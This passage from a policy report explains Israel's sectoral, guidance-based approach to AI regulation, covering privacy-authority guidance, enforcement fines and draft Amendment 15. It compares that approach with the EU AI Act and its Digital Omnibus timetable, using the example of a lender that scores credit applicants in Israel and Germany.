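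In the Institute's view, the underlying problem is that consent is the only legal basis in the current law. The defences apply only to someone already facing legal proceedings, so a company shouldn't rely on them in its planning. EU law offers several other bases, and the Institute tried unsuccessfully to get similar ones into the Israeli law. It wants the Knesset to add them, together with a right to withdraw consent.

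The Institute wrongly claims that the draft assumes the highest security level for every AI system. The Authority expects many AI databases to fall under the medium or high level because of the data they hold, and says only that it will consider the high level for certain others. The Institute also finds the draft too loose on how companies may use data. The Authority asks companies to explain more fully any use beyond the main purpose or a person's reasonable expectations, but under the statute a company cannot use data for a purpose it never disclosed, even if people could have predicted it.

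The Authority does not appear to have replied in public. The Privacy Protection Law and its regulations are binding, but the draft guideline, like the Authority's papers on notice and consent, gives the Authority's interpretation of them, and a court could disagree. However, Or-Hof reports that the Authority intends to enforce its guidelines as if they were binding law. Most companies would probably rather comply than pay to challenge the Authority in court.

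### Later guidance and enforcement

The Authority has since published a guide to privacy-enhancing technologies, which are technical methods of using data while revealing less about individuals, such as adding statistical noise to results so that nobody can trace them to one person. Ravia and Hammer (2026), in *Israeli Privacy Regulator Issues Guidelines on Privacy-Enhancing Technologies in AI Systems*, date the guide to late December 2025, while the law firm Morrison Foerster lists it under February 2026. The guide covers the development, training and use of AI systems, and is meant to help organisations reduce privacy risks while keeping those systems useful. It is advisory, so companies can meet their legal duties in other ways.

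On 9 July 2026 the Authority published recommendations on AI agents, systems that use tools and act with some autonomy to reach a goal. It warned that agents increase the risks to privacy, security, transparency and human control, because they do more than answer questions. The news site ynet reported that the Authority advised people to restrict agents' permissions strictly. These recommendations are also non-binding, and are meant for individuals using agents for personal purposes. Gornitzky thinks they apply even more strongly to organisations, which makes sense because an employee's agent with access to company email can expose far more people than a private user's agent can.

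Trabelsi (2026), in *שנה וחצי לתיקון 13* ("A Year and a Half of Amendment 13"), counted 178 proceedings to enforce the amended law against banks, health funds and local authorities, and reported fines in the hundreds of thousands of shekels. None of the publicly reported fines appears to concern AI.

The Authority fined the municipality of Beit Shemesh NIS 64,000 after a fault exposed welfare information about 4,600 residents through its website, according to Silon (2026), in *עיריית בית שמש נקנסה בעקבות חשיפת מידע של 4,600 תושבים* ("Beit Shemesh Municipality Fined After Exposure of 4,600 Residents' Information"). The municipality was fined even though an outside supplier, which the Authority classed as a holder, ran the system. A lender whose AI vendor leaked customer data should expect similar treatment.

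### European data and the next amendment

The EU restricts the transfer of personal data to countries outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). It recognises Israel's data protection as "adequate", and reaffirmed this in January 2024. European companies can therefore send personal data to Israel without the extra legal safeguards they would need for many other countries. This is valuable to Israel's technology industry, and gives the government a strong reason to keep its privacy law close to Europe's.

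Israel issued special regulations in 2023 to protect the EU's recognition of its privacy law as adequate. A company that receives personal data from the EEA must keep it accurate, limit how long it stores the data and provide a way to delete it. Since 1 January 2025, these duties have also applied to Israeli data in the same database. A developer that combines European and Israeli customer records in one training database must therefore meet these duties for all of them.

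The Ministry of Justice has proposed bringing the main law closer to Europe's as well. IsraelInfo's *Право на забвение* (2026) ("The Right to Be Forgotten") reports that the ministry published a draft Amendment 15 for public comment in early December 2026, partly to preserve the EU's recognition. The draft would give companies several legal bases besides consent, including the performance of a contract and a company's "legitimate interests", and would let people withdraw consent at any time. This is close to what the Israel Democracy Institute had asked for. The examples of legitimate interests include fraud prevention, recruitment and the development of similar services, but not AI training. A developer could argue that training qualifies but could not be sure of succeeding.

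The draft would make impact assessments compulsory for databases that meet at least two risk criteria, such as holding data on 200,000 people or more, containing medical information, or using new technology. The lender in the worked example would meet the size criterion and might well meet the new technology criterion by using AI to score its customers. The draft would also expressly cover foreign companies that serve Israelis, including AI companies that collect data, according to the news site NEWSru. Processing personal data without a legal basis could lead to up to five years in prison.

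The draft amendment still has to pass the Knesset. It omits one European protection that matters particularly for AI, the right to object to decisions an algorithm makes without human involvement. A loan applicant could have her data corrected or erased, but the amendment would not entitle her to have a person reconsider an algorithm's refusal.

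## How the approach compares with the EU AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is the kind of horizontal law that Israel decided against. It applies across industries in every member state and regulates AI according to the risk of each use. It bans some uses, sets detailed duties for high-risk ones, requires disclosure for certain others and leaves most AI alone. The duties fall mainly on providers, who develop a system and market it or put it into use under their own name, and on deployers, who use a system in their work. A company that builds a system for its own use can be both.

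| | Israel's policy | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Guidance for regulators, with no new duties for companies | Binding on companies and public bodies |
| Prohibited uses | None | Social scoring, harmful manipulation, most live facial recognition by police in public places, and several others |
| High-risk uses | No list; each regulator judges the risks in its own field | A list that includes recruitment, credit scoring and many medical devices, with duties on data, records, testing and human oversight |
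| Transparency | People should learn about the AI and get an explanation "in appropriate cases" | Chatbots must identify themselves, AI-made content needs marking, and people can ask for an explanation of some high-risk decisions |
| General-purpose models | No rules; the ministry planned further work | Developers must document their models and summarise the training data; the most capable models also need risk assessments and incident reports |
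| Enforcement | Existing regulators, with the powers they already have | National authorities, and the European Commission's AI Office for general-purpose models |
| Maximum fine | None under the policy, though other laws carry fines | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for a banned use; €15 million or 3% for most other breaches |

Large companies face the higher of the two amounts, and small ones the lower.

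The two approaches are more similar on enforcement than they appear. The EU AI Act usually has the financial supervisor oversee regulated lenders' credit models, so a German bank and an Israeli bank may both answer to their banking supervisor. But the German supervisor will enforce duties that legislators have already written, while the Israeli supervisor must first decide whether any duties are needed.

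### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The high-risk rules for uses such as credit scoring were due on 2 August 2026, but amendments postponed them. The European Commission proposed the amendments in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* on 19 November 2025. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and the European Parliament adopted it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The member states' governments approved it on 29 June. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* dates the amendments' entry into force to 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

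The main dates are now as follows, with the last two confirmed in the Council of the EU's *Timeline*:

- **2 February 2025:** the original bans.
- **2 August 2025:** duties for developers of general-purpose models.
- **2 August 2026:** most of the remaining rules, including the duty to disclose chatbots.
- **2 December 2027:** high-risk systems that stand alone, such as a credit-scoring model.
- **2 August 2028:** high-risk AI built into regulated products.

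The EU's explanation, in the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is that the technical standards were late, as were the national bodies meant to supervise and assess systems. Companies would have had to comply without the tools they were expected to have under the Act.

The amendments also relax some duties. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, rather than ensure that it is sufficient. More companies may use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, where strictly necessary. But legislators also added a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems meant for this purpose and systems without reasonable safeguards that can foreseeably be made to do it. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the AI Office gets a larger enforcement role.

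### One lender in two countries

Suppose a lender in Tel Aviv has built its own scoring model and uses it for loan applicants in Israel and, through a website, in Germany.

**In Israel**, the lender must:

- give applicants the notice that privacy law requires, and have a lawful basis for using their data, usually informed consent;
- secure the data, and let applicants see and correct it;
- obey the general law on discrimination, consumer protection and lending.

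The policy and the financial regulators' report only recommend that the lender disclose the model, explain it, check it for bias and involve a person where necessary. The Privacy Protection Authority's draft guideline would make some of that disclosure a condition of informed consent, but a court might disagree.

**In Germany**, the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already applies because the lender offers a service to people there. If the model alone refuses a loan, the applicant can generally ask for a person to review the refusal. The lender must also help its staff understand AI.

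From 2 December 2027 the AI Act adds much more, because it treats scoring a person's creditworthiness as high-risk. As the provider, the lender will have to:

- manage the model's risks throughout its life, and examine the training data for bias;
- keep technical documentation and logs;
- design the system so that a person can oversee it;
- assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, register it in an EU database, and appoint a representative in the EU.

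As the deployer, the lender will have to assign competent people to oversee the model, monitor its performance, tell applicants that it uses the model, and assess the model's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The Act also entitles a rejected applicant to an explanation of the model's role and the main elements of the decision. Following the EU's technical standards will be optional, but a lender that follows them will be presumed to comply.

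The high-risk duties apply to a model already in service before December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. Lenders update their scoring models often, so disputes are likely over which changes count as significant.

The lender could not avoid the Act by moving its servers or head office out of Europe. The Act covers foreign providers that put a system on the EU market or into use there, and deployers established in the EU. It also covers foreign providers and deployers if the system's output is used in the EU, as a score for a German applicant would be. The Act does not protect the lender's Israeli applicants, even though the same model scores them. They may benefit from better testing, but they don't get the German applicants' rights.

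If the lender's worldwide turnover were €400 million, its maximum fine for most breaches would be €15 million, because that is higher than 3% of its turnover (€12 million). In the earlier example, the fines for two security failures under Israeli privacy law totaled NIS 640,000, and a shekel is worth much less than a euro.

### The government's case against a horizontal law

The Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology argued in its 2022 draft that AI was a young technology and that slow legislation might write outdated rules into law. The EU's experience partly supports this. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT, and legislators later had to add rules for general-purpose models. But the Israeli draft also came out a month before ChatGPT, when the ministry knew much less about how people would use AI than regulators know now.

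The fit with existing regulators is a stronger reason, because the risks of AI vary widely, even within one industry. An earlier government-backed study of AI in finance also concluded that, at that stage, uniform principles across different fields of law would do more harm than good. Neither point rules out a law limited to the riskiest uses. A 2019 committee on AI ethics and regulation, chaired by Karine Nahon, proposed legislation for medium-to-high-risk uses, technical standards for medium-to-low-risk uses, and no legal limits for low-risk uses. The ministry described this proposal in its annex but did not adopt it.

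Relying on regulators also assumes that they have the skills to write AI guidance for their fields and enforce it. IAPP's *Proactive caution* doubts that any of them do, except possibly the Privacy Protection Authority.

Compatibility with foreign rules matters because Israel is a small market whose companies develop largely for export. The drafters worried that uniquely Israeli rules would keep foreign AI products out, and proposed avoiding such rules except in unusual cases. This is a good argument against an original Israeli law, but a weaker one against a law modelled on the EU's. IAPP makes a better version of the argument, which is that foreign rules are still changing and a rigid Israeli law could fall out of step with them. The Omnibus supports this version. If Israel had copied the EU Act with its original dates, Israeli lenders would have faced the high-risk duties 16 months before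 German lenders, unless the Knesset had amended the law in time.

The size of the technology industry explains much of Israel's caution. IAPP, citing a 2023 report by the Israel Innovation Authority, says the industry accounts for 18% of GDP and half of exports and employs more than 400,000 people. Yet companies that sell AI in Europe have to meet the EU's rules whatever Israel does. IAPP expects contracts with foreign customers to promote responsible AI in Israel more than the policy will. A law covering AI in all sectors would therefore probably matter most for systems that companies use only on Israelis, because no foreign customer asks for safeguards on those systems.

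Legislation also faced a practical obstacle. The Israel Tech Policy Institute notes that Israeli governments have struggled to pass innovative laws quickly and have been reforming the privacy law piecemeal since 2011. It considers the flexible framework workable for a period of uncertainty, but not in the long term.

### The replies to the 2022 draft

On 24 December 2022, Shwartz Altshuler, Cahane, Perl and colleagues, a group that included researchers at the Israel Democracy Institute, sent the government a detailed reply, *חוות דעת בעניין מסמך עקרונות מדיניות, רגולציה ואתיקה בתחום הבינה המלאכותית* (2022) ("Opinion on the Document of Principles for Policy, Regulation and Ethics in Artificial Intelligence"). They wanted a horizontal law combined with sectoral regulation, and thought soft law was useful mainly while the government prepared that legislation.

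Voluntary rules depend on commercial goodwill. Companies already have reasons to make reliable products, but not always to make fair ones. The researchers give the example of a credit-scoring company whose "black box" discriminates between customers on forbidden grounds. They also note that Microsoft, IBM and others withheld facial recognition from the police, while Clearview AI kept selling it and police in at least 24 countries used it. The final policy kept the voluntary approach, so this objection still applies. The financial regulators' later recommendations on bias and liability would address it if the regulators made them binding.

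The draft did not ban any uses of AI. The researchers asked Israel to adopt at least the bans in the EU's proposal, including those on social scoring and on live biometric identification by the police, with narrow exceptions for national security. They said a ban could be temporary, lasting until the risks became clearer. The final policy still contains no bans. The EU added its ban on sexual deepfakes to the Act eight months after the Commission proposed the Omnibus. This weakens the claim that legislation is always too slow for AI, although changing an existing law is easier than passing a new one.

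The researchers argued that companies have little reason to join a sandbox if no binding rules apply to them. This is right about AI-specific rules but too broad as a general claim, because banks and hospitals already face many binding rules that a sandbox could relax.

**Israel could become a "backyard" for practices that other countries ban.** The reply cites a 2022 study by Yom-Tov and Ofran, which linked new privacy laws in the EU and California to a shift of clinical trials to countries with weaker data protection. It also cites Israel's binary options industry, which sold risky bets to investors abroad until the Knesset made this a crime. These cases make the danger plausible, but they do not show that AI developers have moved to Israel to escape the EU Act. Many of the Act's duties have not taken effect yet, so it may be too early to tell.

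A related worry was that Israel would protect Europeans better than its own citizens. This has been less of a problem in privacy since 2025, when the duties that covered European data began to cover Israeli data in the same database. The gap in credit scoring will widen in December 2027.

The draft left out government. Public bodies use AI to allocate benefits, collect taxes and enforce the law, and their purchasing requirements influence what private companies build. The researchers therefore thought that separate policies for the public and private sectors would lead to duplication and contradictions. The ministry still kept them separate. The State Comptroller later found that few public bodies had an AI strategy or policy, which supports the researchers' criticism.

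The researchers also objected to the ministry's leading role because its purpose is to promote industry, and they wanted the Ministry of Justice to lead the legislation. They asked for quicker changes to the laws on copyright, privacy, evidence and government procurement. Amendment 13 has since updated the privacy law. The Ministry of Justice's copyright opinion, issued a few days before the reply, dealt with the training of models but not with the researchers' question of who owns what a model produces.

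The Tachlith Institute, a think tank, and the Federmann Cyber Security Research Center at the Hebrew University gave a more moderate response. They called the decision not to pass an economy-wide law "rational and understandable" but thought each regulator could pick and choose among the draft's principles. They expected the approach to work least well for general-purpose AI, because it falls in no single regulator's field.

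Their main proposal was a national regulator with binding authority over other regulators. It would set policy for AI used across industries, issue guidelines to sectoral regulators, and hear complaints about their decisions. The government had proposed something similar for cyber defence in a 2018 draft law. The final policy gave the Coordination Center none of this authority.

They also wanted every regulator to use the same method, which the legal scholars Crootof and Ard had published in 2021. A bank supervisor would first ask what is uncertain: whether existing rules cover the scoring model, whether applying them gives a sensible result, or whether the supervisor has the powers and skills to decide. It would then decide whether to allow the model for now or restrict it. Finally, it would extend the old rules, write new ones or propose a new legal regime. This method is more precise than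 anything in the policy's English summary, and would make it easier to see why two regulators reached different answers. The closest equivalent in the final policy is the shared risk management tool.

The two institutions generally accepted soft law, but wanted binding accountability where AI has an immediate and significant effect on human rights, or where waiting would make later regulation too difficult. Credit scoring arguably meets the first condition. Their own test case was the algorithms that filter posts on social networks.

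### Movement towards binding rules

Israel took part in negotiating the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and signed it on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The convention's duties will bind Israel only if it ratifies, which it does not appear to have done. Even then, the effect on a private lender could be small, because the convention applies fully to public authorities and companies acting for them but lets each state choose how to address the risks from other private companies. It could have more effect on the public sector, which the 2023 policy leaves out.

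The Knesset came closer to a binding AI rule in the summer of 2026, when a bill with special provisions for the coming election included a duty to label digitally created or edited propaganda that viewers might mistake for an authentic recording. Simcha Rothman, who chaired the Constitution, Law and Justice Committee, proposed a Hebrew label modelled on the word "deepfake", partly to match European legislation. Kikar HaShabbat's *תעמולת AI בבחירות* (2026) ("AI Propaganda in the Elections") reports that an election official warned the committee on 29 June that anyone with a phone could now fake an announcement that the polling stations had closed. Other members wanted a substantial penalty, while Rothman preferred a narrow definition because breaking the rule would be a criminal offence.

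NEWSru.co.il's *Законопроект о выборах в Кнессет 26-го созыва утвержден к голосованию* (2026) ("Bill on Elections to the 26th Knesset Approved for a Vote") reported that the committee approved the bill for its first reading on 6 July. Israel National News' *Knesset approves Elections Law for the 26th Knesset* (2026) reported that the Knesset had passed the elections law by 17 July. By then the Knesset had also voted to dissolve itself. It is unclear whether the final law kept the labelling duty.

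Israel still has no general AI law. Its binding rules on AI are more likely to come through laws on other subjects, such as the draft Amendment 15 to the privacy law. That could protect people well in those fields, but it would leave the gaps between fields that the critics warned about in 2022.

In the final policy, the Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology said it was considering future work on foundation models, which are general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many tasks, and on frontier AI, the most capable models of the time. It set no deadline, and Israel does not appear to have issued a dedicated policy on either since. The Privacy Protection Authority's guidance on training data and AI agents covers part of the subject, but only where personal information is involved.

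An Israeli lender that builds its scoring system on a foreign general-purpose model may benefit from European law without being subject to it. The EU Act requires the model's developer to inform companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limits. A developer that sells the same model worldwide could easily give the lender the same information, but no Israeli AI rule requires it to.
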